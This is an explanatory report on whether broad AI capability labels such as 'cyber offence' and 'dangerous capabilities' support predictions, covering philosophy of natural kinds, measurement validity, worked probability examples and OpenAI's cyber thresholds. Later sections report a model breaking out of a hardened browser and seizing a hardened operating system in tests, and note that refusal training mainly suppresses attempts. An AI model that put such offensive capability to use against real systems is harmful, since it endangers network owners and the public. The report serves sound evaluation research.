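# Whether broad AI capability categories support predictions or only summarise test scores

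## What it means for a capability category to support predictions

AI developers, regulators and journalists describe AI systems by their capabilities, saying for example that a system is strong at mathematics, writes good software or has reached a worrying level in cyber offence. These descriptions rest mostly on test results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) counts 40 rows of language test results in the release of the Chinese model Qwen3.5 and 43 in that of its rival Kimi K2.5. Grouping the rows under a few capability names makes such a table readable, but it is less clear whether the names also help predict results that are not in the table.

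Suppose a model does well on three tests that its developer labels "cyber offence". A security team may want to know how the model would do on a fourth such test, whether it could break into a real company network, and how well its successor will do next year. The three results help answer all of these questions if the label supports predictions, but if it only summarises scores, they show only how the model did on those three tests. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that evaluation always involves prediction, since declaring a system fit for purpose means predicting that it will perform acceptably on tasks it has not yet faced. The gap between test and use is especially wide for language models because, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out, researchers assess them as general-purpose systems, while users typically care about a few specific tasks of their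 own.

### Tests, scores and what may lie behind them

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a dataset paired with a scoring metric. Evaluators run the same benchmark on many AI models to compare the results. If the dataset is 300 chemistry questions and the metric is the share of correct answers, a model that answers 210 correctly scores 70%. A capability category is a label, such as "mathematics" or "cyber offence", that someone gives to a group of tasks or benchmarks.

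An aggregate score is one number computed from several test results, such as the average of a chemistry score and a translation score. The tests need not have anything in common, and the weights in such averages can be accidental. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam with 303 questions in chemistry and 1,763 in law. A plain average over all questions gives law almost six times the weight of chemistry, although there is no prior reason to think law is the better indicator of general intelligence.

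Correlation measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together across models. If five models finish in the same order on two tests, the correlation between their rankings is 1. It is near 0 if their order on one test doesn't help predict their order on the other.

A latent variable is a quantity that nobody observes directly, but that researchers infer from the pattern of scores and use to explain it. "Mathematical ability", inferred from ten mathematics tests, is an example. Sühr and colleagues write the simplest version of the idea as

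Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where Xᵢ is the score on test i, ξ is the hidden ability, αᵢ is a constant that reflects how easy the test is, and εᵢ is noise. The number λᵢ, known as the factor loading, gives the strength of the link between ability and score. On a test with a constant of 20 and a loading of 0.5, models with abilities of 40 and 80 should score about 40 and 60. With a constant of 10 and a loading of 0.1 they should score 14 and 18, and noise could easily hide the difference.

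This equation describes a reflective measure, in which an underlying ability causes the scores. Three thermometers in a room agree because the temperature moves them all, and a fourth would show much the same. In a formative measure, someone defines the quantity by combining the scores. The Apgar score, which hospital staff use to rate the condition of newborn babies, adds up five signs such as heart rate and breathing. Desai and colleagues mention it as a composite whose parts need not correlate. Four of the signs may be poor predictors of the fifth, but the total can still be useful.

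If "cyber offence" is a reflective category, high scores on three tests are evidence about a fourth. If it is a list of skills that evaluators grouped together because each could contribute to an attack, the fourth skill needs its own test. The same question applies to the broader class of "dangerous capabilities", whose members can all lead to severe harm but do not necessarily share a mechanism. Correlated scores do not settle the question. Sühr and colleagues observe that correlated benchmarks may well measure something in common, but that this might just be a combination of model size and the amount of training data.

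### Projectibility

A category is projectible when finding a property in some of its members is good reason to expect it in others that nobody has yet examined. The idea goes back to a riddle the American philosopher Nelson Goodman posed some seventy years ago. Call an object "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. As *Methodological Blind Spots in Machine Learning Fairness* (2019) sets out, if all emeralds are green, the next one first seen after the date will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. The observations support both predictions equally. Banning words that mention a date does not help, because, as *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recalls, one can define "green" in terms of "grue" and its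 mirror image "bleen", and the definition of "green" then mentions the date. A good fit with past observations is thus not enough to make a label projectible. Projectibility also comes in degrees. Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, contrasts "tiger", which supports predictions about diet, speed and behaviour, with "discovered on a Tuesday", which supports hardly any. Theories of natural kinds try to explain the difference.

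### Four ranges of prediction

Labels for AI capabilities can run into a version of Goodman's problem. High scores on three multiple-choice tests about computer security fit the descriptions "good at cyber offence" and "good at multiple-choice questions about security" equally well. Only a task in another format can distinguish between them. It therefore matters how much the new case differs from the old ones, and it can differ in at least four ways.

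The shortest step is from a benchmark score to new items of the same benchmark. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a system that answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set. Evaluators can expect a similar result on further questions from that set. If the 60% comes from a random sample of 200 questions, the margin of error is about seven points either way. This forecast requires no concept of a cyber capability, only that the new questions come from the same mix. Burden gives the example of a system that finds paths through mazes. Its success rate depends on which mazes the tester included, but the largest size of maze it reliably solves is a property of the system and should still hold for a different batch. Even such properties are of limited use if performance does not follow difficulty,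 as with a chess computer that could defeat a world champion and lose to an amateur.

A category label starts to matter when it is used to predict scores on new benchmarks that share it. Social IQA asks about people's intentions and reactions, and Physical IQA asks about the use of everyday objects. Gevers and Daelemans (2026) explain in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* that if the two names correspond to distinct abilities, Social IQA should be the better predictor of performance on other social tasks, and Physical IQA of performance on other tasks about physical events. These predictions must hold even though the new tasks may differ from the old in format, length and difficulty.

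Outcomes outside testing, such as whether an attacker gets into a network with a model's help, are further still. Barnett and Thiergart point out that real tasks do not come from standard sets, so evaluators have to assume that their test tasks are good stand-ins for real ones. According to *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), researchers rarely check this assumption against actual deployments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour.

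Tests can understate a model's capability because results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, software and computing budget that evaluators use to draw out its best performance. Barnett and Thiergart cite CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, where GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With supporting software from a later project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. An attacker with better tools than the evaluator may likewise get better performance from a model than the evaluator did.

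Finally, a forecaster may want to make predictions about models not yet built. These have no scores, so the forecaster has to apply a relationship found among existing models. AI companies' safety policies do this when they rely on precursor capabilities, which are milder abilities that should appear before dangerous ones and give warning of them. Barnett and Thiergart think the assumption that precursors will appear first is poorly supported, partly because a third factor could produce the precursor and the dangerous capability at the same time. New training methods can also change what a score means. A comparison between groups of test-takers is valid only if members of both groups with the same ability have the same chances of each score, a condition known as measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume this condition holds even between language models.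 A developer can raise one model's MMLU score by training it on legal questions, and they say it would be absurd to claim that its general intelligence had risen too.

### The comparison with a general score

At any of these distances, a category may predict well simply because models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed a leaderboard snapshot in which every pair among twelve benchmarks correlated positively. An average of cyber scores will then predict scores on a new cyber test tolerably well, but an average of chemistry and history scores might do the same.

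In this report, a category counts as useful for forecasting only if it predicts better than a single general score does, a standard known here as incremental prediction. Zhu adapts this standard from incremental validity, a criterion that Sechrest proposed for psychological tests in 1963. Gevers and Daelemans likewise ask whether commonsense scores add information beyond indicators of general capability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, sets a related requirement for correlations. Scores on mathematics benchmarks such as AIME 2024 and MathBench should correlate with one another, and more strongly than they do with scores on other kinds of tests. Measurement theorists call these two properties convergent and discriminant validity. Both are part of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures.

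In an invented example, five models have taken four cyber tests and sixteen tests of other kinds, all scored as percentages. An analyst hides the results of the fourth cyber test and forecasts them twice, first from each model's average on the other three cyber tests and then from its average on all nineteen remaining tests. For simplicity, the tests are equally hard overall, so each average can serve as the forecast.

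| Model | Cyber 1 | Cyber 2 | Cyber 3 | Cyber average | General average | Cyber 4 (hidden) | Error from cyber average | Error from general average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 25 | 25 | 30 | 28 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 40 | 35 | 45 | 40 | 50 | 44 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 60 | 50 | 55 | 55 | 40 | 52 | 3 | 12 |
| D | 55 | 65 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 61 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 80 | 75 | 70 | 75 | 65 | 70 | 5 | 5 |
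| Mean | | | | | | | 3.2 | 6.8 |

The forecast from the cyber average misses by 3.2 points and the forecast from the general average by 6.8, so in this case the category passes. Almost all of this advantage comes from models C and D, whose cyber results are out of line with their general level. If every model had been equally good at everything, the two forecasts would have been the same, and the analyst could not have told whether the category was useful. A forecast halfway between the two misses by only 2.0 points, which suggests that each average contains information the other lacks.

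If the hidden results were instead 32, 48, 38, 71 and 66, the general average would be off by 1.6 points, the cyber average by 10.4 and the halfway forecast by 5.4. Adding the cyber average would make the forecast worse than using the general average alone, so the cyber category would summarise three tests without helping to predict the fourth. The cyber average would still have a correlation of 0.78 with the hidden results, so that correlation alone is not enough to show that the label supports predictions.

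Five models are far too few for a real study. Gevers and Daelemans tested 23, Desai and colleagues 53, and Zhu had 96 model configurations with complete scores. Since real tests differ in difficulty, researchers also have to fit a forecasting rule on some models and measure its error on others. Zhu recalculated the summary scores each time without the benchmark being predicted, so that its results couldn't influence the forecast. Gevers and Daelemans held back a whole family of related models at a time.

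There are fair reasons to keep reporting results under a category label even when the category fails this standard. The cyber average uses only three tests, while the general average uses many more, and the available tests may measure a distinct ability badly. A regulator may also want a separate cyber figure because cyber attacks do harm. But these reasons don't justify expecting a model with a high cyber score to do better on other cyber tasks than its general level would predict.

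### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Philosophical argument can clarify when a category with very different members might still support generalisations, but it cannot establish that any particular AI category does. The documents in which companies and evaluators define their categories show whether they grouped the tests by a supposed common mechanism, by a common consequence or for convenience. Correlations among scores show whether tests under one label are more closely related than tests under different labels. Forecasts of hidden benchmark scores apply the incremental standard directly, but only to predictions about new benchmarks. Forecasts of success on single tasks can show whether a description of a task's demands predicts success better than the name of its category. Experiments that change one ability and then measure the others help distinguish a shared cause from the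 general tendency of good models to be good at most things. Only comparisons with outcomes outside the test, such as completed attacks or working software, directly check whether a score predicts performance in use.

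## Philosophical arguments about categories with mixed members

A model that finds flaws in one program might be expected to find them in another. There is less obvious reason to expect a model that gives expert help with dangerous viruses to also be good at breaking into networks, yet evaluators call both abilities "dangerous capabilities". Philosophers have long debated whether a class whose members differ this much can support predictions. Their examples are mostly minerals, money and pain, but much of what they say also applies to AI.

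### Jade and money

Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, argues against mixed categories using the example of jade. Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that people once took to be one. Their molecular structures differ, so "jade is green" combines a claim about jadeite with a claim about nephrite. If the millions of green samples on record all turned out to be jadeite, they would fit "jade is green" but provide no evidence about nephrite, so the general claim should no longer count as well confirmed.

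Kim also shows why some either-or classes cannot support predictions. Green emeralds fit the statement "everything that is an emerald or a flamingo is green" as well as they fit "all emeralds are green". If they confirmed the longer statement, they would also confirm its consequence that flamingos are green. Kim's objection applies only to classes whose members lack a relevant similarity. Emeralds can be described as "African emeralds or non-African emeralds", and the class still supports predictions about colour, because emeralds from different continents resemble each other in the ways that matter for their colour.

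"Dangerous capability" may be a mixed category like jade, which includes two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose evaluators study ten models and find that each loses the ability to help with dangerous biology when its developer removes certain papers from the training data. They might conclude that filtering the data removes dangerous capabilities, but all ten results concern biology. A model could learn to persuade people from almost any kind of text, so the conclusion might well not hold for persuasion, just as a finding about jadeite might not hold for nephrite.

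Kim's argument is mainly about psychology. Many philosophers hold that very different physical structures can produce the same mental state, so a human, a reptile and an imaginary Martian could all be in pain. Suppose psychologists have confirmed in humans that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety. Kim argues that this holds because of how human brains work, so there is no reason to expect it of a Martian with a different kind of brain. He thinks there can be theories of human pain and of reptilian pain, but a general theory of pain would only be a list of such theories, just as a theory of jade would be a theory of jadeite plus a theory of nephrite.

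This argument raises a problem about models as well as tasks, since two models may reach the same score in different ways. Kim thinks a science of human psychology is possible only because humans happen not to differ hugely in the relevant respects. Language models with similar architectures and training data may also be alike enough for results to carry over from one to another. A model trained in a new way could be more like the Martian, and results from other models might not apply to it.

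Kim was responding to Fodor (1974), who had argued in *Special Sciences* that a science can have laws about things with nothing physical in common. His example is Gresham's law, the economic rule that bad money drives out good. Paying with strings of shell beads, paying with dollar bills and signing a cheque have little in common physically, but if Gresham's law is true, it applies to all of them. Fodor accepts that such laws have exceptions, which a more basic science may be able to explain. Economists could remove the exceptions by treating every physical form of money as a separate kind, but they would then have no general law.

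Fodor and Kim agree that joining unrelated things with "or" doesn't create a useful category. Fodor gives the example that it is a law that sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrates, and a law that friction produces heat. He denies that there is a further law by which "sunlight on plants or friction" produces "carbohydrates or heat". He and Kim disagree about whether things with different physical make-ups count as unrelated. The dispute continued after Kim's paper. McClamrock rejects Kim's conclusion in *Emergence Unscathed*, and Fodor (1997) returned to the topic in *Special sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years*.

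A forecaster can leave this dispute unsettled but needs to ask what could make a mixed class behave uniformly. Beads, bills and cheques behave alike as money because people accept each of them expecting others to do the same. People may also respond in similar ways to different dangerous capabilities. A developer might restrict access to a model after finding any one of them, and criminals might become more interested in it. Generalisations about these responses could hold across the whole class, much as Gresham's law holds across forms of money. But they are about how people treat a model, and don't help predict its cyber score from its biology score. It is also true that every dangerous capability could lead to severe harm, but only because evaluators define the term that way.

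### Clusters of properties and degrees of projectibility

Later philosophers looked for a way to tell which classes with varied members support predictions. One of them, Richard Boyd, proposed that natural kinds are clusters of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Biological species are the standard example. Not every tiger has every typical trait, since some are white and some have three legs. But stripes, teeth, diet and hunting behaviour tend to occur together because tigers inherit them from common ancestors and breed with one another. This mechanism is why someone who observes a few of the traits can expect the others.

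On this account, dangerous capabilities form a kind if something causes models to acquire them together. One plausible candidate is the ability to keep track of many steps. Attacking a network and planning a laboratory procedure both require it, so a model that loses track after the tenth step will do badly at both. Researchers can look for such shared mechanisms by experimenting on the inner workings of models. However, keeping track of many steps also helps with tax returns and holiday planning. A mechanism that improves nearly everything would be a reason to treat a model's abilities as one large cluster, rather than to treat the dangerous ones as a separate kind.

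Matthew Slater, another American philosopher, dropped the requirement of a mechanism. He requires only that the cluster be stable, meaning that having some of its properties makes the others likely, and would still do so under a suitable range of changed circumstances. If biology, cyber and persuasion scores rose together for several years in models from many developers, that would be some evidence of a stable cluster, whatever the cause. His account suits AI evaluation fairly well, because evaluators have many scores but know much less about how models produce them.

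It is hard to know how far the stability extends. Suppose the pattern has held in forty models that all learned from similar collections of web pages, and a developer then trains a model almost entirely on computer code. A forecaster who knows only the pattern has little basis for deciding whether it will hold again, but one who knows what produced it can ask whether the new training leaves that cause in place. So Slater's account may be enough for predictions about models much like the existing ones, while predictions about new types of model require something closer to Boyd's.

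Projectibility comes in degrees, as Valero's examples showed, and the degree can differ from one property to another. Knowing that an animal is a pet is good evidence that it has a name but poor evidence about its anatomy. One simple measure of projectibility is how much finding a property in some members of a category raises the probability of finding it in the next one. In Kim's jade example, the increase is zero. For "dangerous capability", it might be large among models from one developer and negligible between models built five years apart.

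A drawback of the graded view is that a single failed prediction no longer refutes a category. Anyone who claims that a label is "somewhat" projectible should therefore specify how projectible it is, for which property and over what range of models. Otherwise, it is hard to imagine a test result that would count against the claim.

### The comparison with poisons

Poisons are another class that people define by a consequence. Cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, carbon monoxide takes oxygen's place in the blood, and botulinum toxin blocks the signals from nerves to muscles. A toxicologist who knows only that a bottle contains poison can't say what symptoms it would cause or which antidote would help.

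She can say much more if she learns that the bottle contains a cholinesterase inhibitor. Cholinesterase is an enzyme that breaks down acetylcholine, one of the chemicals that carry signals between nerves and from nerves to muscles. When an inhibitor blocks the enzyme, acetylcholine builds up, and the victim typically has narrow pupils, heavy salivation, weak muscles and trouble breathing. Many insecticides work this way, as do nerve agents such as sarin. A doctor can expect these signs from an inhibitor she has never encountered, and the drug atropine to relieve several of them.

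Even this category supports some predictions better than others. Pralidoxime, a drug that frees the enzyme from many organophosphate insecticides, is much less useful against carbamate insecticides, from which the enzyme recovers by itself. The category also includes substances that few people would call poisons, such as the cholinesterase inhibitors that doctors prescribe for Alzheimer's disease. A category that is useful for predicting symptoms can therefore include both harmful and useful substances.

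Toxicology looks much as Kim would expect, with separate theories for separate mechanisms and no detailed theory of poison in general. The general label still supports useful rules, mostly about handling. Parents should keep all poisons out of children's reach, and a larger dose is usually worse than a smaller one. Similarly, it may be sensible for a developer to store every model with a dangerous capability more securely, even if the capabilities have nothing else in common.

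The analogy suggests that evaluators should look for narrower groups of tasks that share a mechanism. Finding memory errors in software might be one such group. It would probably include both defensive and offensive tasks, since a programmer has to find an error before repairing it. A model's results on harmless repair work could then be evidence of how useful it would be in an attack. An official list of dangerous capabilities that leaves out the harmless tasks could therefore omit some of the best predictors.

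The analogy is misleading in one respect, because two bottles of poison need not be related, whereas two capabilities of one model come from the same training. A chemical plant is a better comparison. If inspectors discover that a plant can make one nerve agent, they have reason to suspect that it can make others, because the same equipment and staff could make them. A warning about one of a model's dangerous capabilities is much stronger evidence of others if those capabilities are like the plant's products than if they are like the bottles.

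### A calculation with three dangers

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose evaluators are concerned about three independent dangers, in biology, cyber offence and persuasion, and each has a probability of 0.2 of being present in a given model. The probability that the model has none of them is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so the probability that it has at least one is 0.488.

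A security team now hears only that the model has "a dangerous capability". Of every 1,000 models in this example, about 488 would have at least one of the three dangers, including 200 with the cyber danger. The team should therefore raise its estimate for cyber offence from 0.2 to 200/488, or about 0.41. The estimate rises only because cyber offence is one of the three dangers that could have led to the warning, so the rise doesn't show that the category supports predictions.

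Suppose the team then learns that the model has the biology danger, but nothing about the other two. Of the 200 models with the biology danger, 40 also have the cyber danger, so the probability goes back to 0.2. The general warning no longer affects the probability, because the biology danger fully accounts for it. If the team had instead learned that the model lacks the biology danger, only the other two dangers could explain the warning, and the probability of the cyber danger would rise to 0.56.

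A shared cause changes these results. Suppose one model in five has high general ability. A model with high ability has each danger with probability 0.6, and any other model has each with probability 0.1. Among models of the same level, the dangers are still independent. The overall probability of each danger is still 0.2, because 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2.

Out of 1,000 models, 200 now have high ability, and 120 of these have the biology danger. Among the other 800, 80 have it. High-ability models therefore make up 120 of the 200 models with the biology danger, so if the team learns that a model has this danger, it should put the probability of high ability at 0.6. The probability of the cyber danger becomes 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is twice its starting value.

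| What the team knows about the model | Probability of the cyber danger if the dangers are independent | Probability of the cyber danger with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| It has at least one of the three dangers | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| It has at least one, but not biology | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| It has the biology danger | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| It does not have the biology danger | 0.20 | 0.15 |
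| It has the biology and persuasion dangers | 0.20 | 0.55 |

The first three rows are fairly similar in the two columns, so a bare warning about "a dangerous capability" is little evidence of whether the dangers are connected. The last three rows are more informative. If the dangers are independent, the estimate for cyber offence stays at 0.2 whatever the results in biology and persuasion, but with the shared cause it ranges from 0.15 to 0.55 depending on those results.

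In this example, however, the shared cause is general ability, so a forecaster who already knew a model's general ability would not need the biology result to predict the cyber danger. A model with high ability has a 0.6 probability of the cyber danger, whether or not it has the biology danger. The two dangers are correlated, but grouping them under one label would not improve on predictions from a perfect measure of general ability. Real measures are imperfect, so the biology result might still improve the prediction a little.

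The label would be more useful for prediction if the shared cause were specific to dangerous capabilities. Suppose that all the models have the same general ability, but one developer in five has left material about both pathogens and hacking in the training data. If this material affects the probabilities as high ability did above, a biology result again raises the probability of the cyber danger from 0.2 to 0.4, which a general score could not do. But if some developers specialise in code and others in biology, a strong biology result could lower the estimate for cyber offence.

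### When a model has a capability

The calculation assumes that a model either has a capability or lacks it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose, roughly, that a model can do something if it would reliably succeed at it if it "tried". They put "tried" in quotation marks to avoid claiming that models have intentions.

In their more exact version, an evaluator first chooses queries to represent the capability and decides what counts as success. Relative to these choices, the model has the capability if, under some set of background conditions, the outputs best explained as aiming at the task reliably succeed across the queries. Background conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method for sampling answers. Since one suitable set of conditions is enough, failure under a single prompt does not prove that the model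 lacks the capability.

Harding and Sharadin propose changing the input to find out whether an output aims at a task. If a user asks for 23 + 34 and the model answers 57, it may be adding. If it is, the answer should change when the user replaces 23 with 24, and stay the same when the user writes "plus" instead of the symbol. But if the user had first told the model to answer 57 to everything, the answer would be correct but would not change with the numbers, so it would be no evidence that the model can add.

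Such changes can also help with Goodman's problem of choosing between labels that fit the same results. Harding and Sharadin cite research on BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from simple rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which these rules gave the wrong answer, BERT's performance fell. The original scores fitted both "can judge what follows" and "can match words", so researchers needed new examples to distinguish between them.

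The analysis is especially relevant to dangerous capabilities because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. According to Harding and Sharadin, this training mostly makes a model less likely to try and does not much affect how well it does when it tries. Their evaluation procedure therefore discards outputs that were not attempts and measures the success rate among the rest. They add that evaluators should be wary of conclusions based on attempts at only a narrow range of queries. They also discuss a hypothetical model that no prompt could get to attempt a harmful task. It seems natural to say that such a model has lost the ability, even if it would succeed if it tried. One possible remedy is to require that the model have a practically available action that would lead to success.

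This analysis allows for capabilities that cover many tasks. An evaluator can choose a varied set of queries to represent "cyber offence" and test whether the model succeeds across them, but the result depends on the mix. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of tasks that involve websites and 5% of those that involve the software built into devices. If nine tasks in ten involve websites, it succeeds 86% of the time and might count as reliable. With equal numbers of each, its success rate is 50%. The claim that this model "can do cyber offence" is therefore about a particular set of tasks, and a different set could lead to the opposite conclusion.

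The analysis is harder to apply to "dangerous capability", because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to try to do something dangerous in general, or which changes to a query would be relevant to that aim. An evaluator can instead apply the analysis separately to biology, cyber offence and persuasion, and count a model as having a dangerous capability if it passes in at least one of them. This gives the label a clear meaning, but the dangers remain as unconnected as they were in the first version of the calculation.

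In an example from Harding and Sharadin, an art expert who can spot forged Yuan dynasty vases may or may not be able to spot forged Ming vases. His success with the first is evidence about the second only if the two are similar enough. Their analysis explains when a broad capability claim is true, but it does not specify how similar is enough, so it does not show that tests on one part of a category are evidence about another. They also observe that evaluators have no benchmark for most capabilities of interest, so people infer these capabilities from results in other areas, which relies on projectibility.

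### Three accounts of validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because labels such as "reasoning" cover many different tests in psychology too. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what makes a test a valid measure of such an ability.

Cronbach and Meehl published the oldest of these arguments in 1955. They define an ability by its place in a "nomological network", the set of its expected relations to other abilities and to observable results. Under one theory, for example, reasoning might correlate with working memory and have little to do with emotional intelligence. If scores on the corresponding tests are related in these ways, researchers have some support for the claim that the reasoning test measures reasoning in the theory's sense.

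Messick, in 1989, and later Kane treated validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a test score, not of the score itself. On their account, someone who uses a score has to state the intended conclusion, list the assumptions behind it and give evidence for each. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, by Freiesleben and Sebastian Zezulka, applies Kane's approach to AI benchmarks. The argument from a score to a claim about a whole field of tasks has several steps, including generalising from the test items to similar items, to other benchmarks and to the task in the abstract. A weakness in any step can undermine the conclusion.

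The paper's example is ImageNet, a large benchmark on which models sort pictures into classes. When researchers rebuilt its test set by the same method, models scored about 11 to 14% worse on the new pictures but ranked in the same order. ImageNet rankings also carry over well to several other image benchmarks. The category "image classification" therefore supports predictions about which of two models will do better on other image tests much more strongly than predictions about their exact scores.

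Borsboom's 2004 account is the most demanding. It requires that the ability exists and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. This is close to the reflective measure that Sühr and colleagues describe, but it also requires the hidden ability to be real. A test of "cyber offence" would be valid only if models had such an attribute and stronger models scored higher because they had more of it.

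Freiesleben argues that Cronbach and Meehl's account is the best of the three for current work on language models. He objects to Borsboom's causal account mainly because nobody has shown that models contain anything that corresponds to reasoning or morality. Researchers have identified parts of models that handle narrow matters such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge, but the evidence for broad abilities is fragmentary. If defenders of Borsboom's account replied that a capability is only a pattern of behaviour, they would have to give up the causal claim, because success on one kind of task doesn't cause success on another. Freiesleben also thinks that ceasing to speak of capabilities altogether would be too restrictive, since the words are useful for describing and predicting what models do.

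Freiesleben objects that Messick and Kane say little about what "reasoning" means. Kane himself accepts that conclusions about theoretical abilities usually need a network to support them. Freiesleben therefore wants researchers to draw up the network before they build the benchmark. As a starting point, he suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them and a general factor at the top. Researchers would design tests for the tasks, combine the results into capability scores and compare the correlations among these scores with what the theory predicts.

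Freiesleben allows that Kane's approach will become more useful when people turn to the legal and ethical uses of scores, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* treats accounts like Kane's and Borsboom's as complementary. For "dangerous capability", Kane's approach already seems the most natural. A network would have to specify how biology, cyber offence and persuasion should be related, which a definition by consequence does not do. But a regulator can still defend a rule that any one of them should lead to stronger safeguards by weighing the expected harms against the rule's drawbacks, even if the three scores are uncorrelated.

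One objection to Freiesleben's proposal is Borsboom's argument that few psychological terms have a network precise enough to pick out a single ability. Freiesleben replies that psychologists struggle to give many tests to the same people, whereas researchers can easily run one model on many benchmarks. This deals with the shortage of data, but it is less clear that it supplies the theory, because more correlations will not by themselves show which ones a reasoning test should have.

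Borsboom also insisted that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben agrees that correlations cannot prove a causal claim, but answers that real causes would produce them, so a network that fits the scores has passed a necessary test. Even without such causes, he thinks a good fit gives partial support for using the vocabulary of human psychology. A good fit may be enough for forecasts about similar models. Borsboom's objection has more force for a model trained in a new way, for the same reason that Slater's stable clusters are a weaker guide to such a model than Boyd's mechanisms.

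Another worry is that the suggested network describes people. Freiesleben admits that reasoning may be related to other abilities differently in language models, and he cites studies in which models do very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory. He starts with the human theory because readers will take the word "reasoning" in its human sense anyway. This also makes the label risky for forecasting. If the relations differ, a reader who expects a strong reasoner to have good working memory will be wrong about these models.

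When the scores and the network disagree, either the tests or the theory could be wrong, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Freiesleben thinks the benchmarks should often be suspected first, since AI researchers are still learning how to design them well. This is reasonable, but a researcher who always blames the benchmark will never have to give up a category. It would help if researchers wrote down, before testing, which correlations the category predicts and how large an error would count against it.

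## How capability categories are built from tests

Developers of the most advanced AI models publish policies that list the abilities they consider dangerous and the steps they will take when a model has them. These policies also explain why the developers group certain tests under one label, so they are useful evidence about what the labels mean. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), one of the more detailed, is used by the company to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. In 2026, OpenAI applied both of the framework's cyber ratings, High and Critical, for the first time.

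### Cyber offence, from harm to decision

OpenAI begins with the severe harm it wants to prevent, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. In its cyber scenarios, attackers use a model to automate existing kinds of attack and carry out many more of them, or a single person uses a model to break into military or industrial systems.

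OpenAI uses these scenarios to work out which capabilities a model would need. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that now limit the scale of cyber operations. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. It reaches Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks for them (zero-day exploits). It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-protected targets, given only a broad goal.

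Each threshold joins two abilities with "or", much like the mixed classes that Kim and Fodor discuss. One model rated High might run long operations with familiar methods, while another might only find and exploit flaws. A security team that knows only the rating can't tell which to expect. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on an online forum, calls the High threshold vague and adds that models could make human attackers far more effective before automating anything.

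OpenAI can't test a model on a real power grid, so it uses proxy tasks. Some are automated tests, each with an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical. Others are slower "deep dives", such as attacks by human experts or studies by outside evaluators. A typical automated test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's models improved from 27% to 76% on one such exercise between August and November 2025, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), and the company began to plan as though each new model could reach High.

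OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, which its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) described as a precaution. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model then in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached Critical.

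Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Because the training data might have included details of those flaws, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

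These results fit the first Critical condition. They are much weaker evidence for the second, so the "Critical" label doesn't establish that Astra can plan a whole campaign from a broad goal. The first condition also requires success on many critical systems, but the tests that OpenAI describes in detail involve one browser engine, one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also used other benchmarks, but generalising from a few systems to many still assumes that the ability to find flaws carries over to untested systems.

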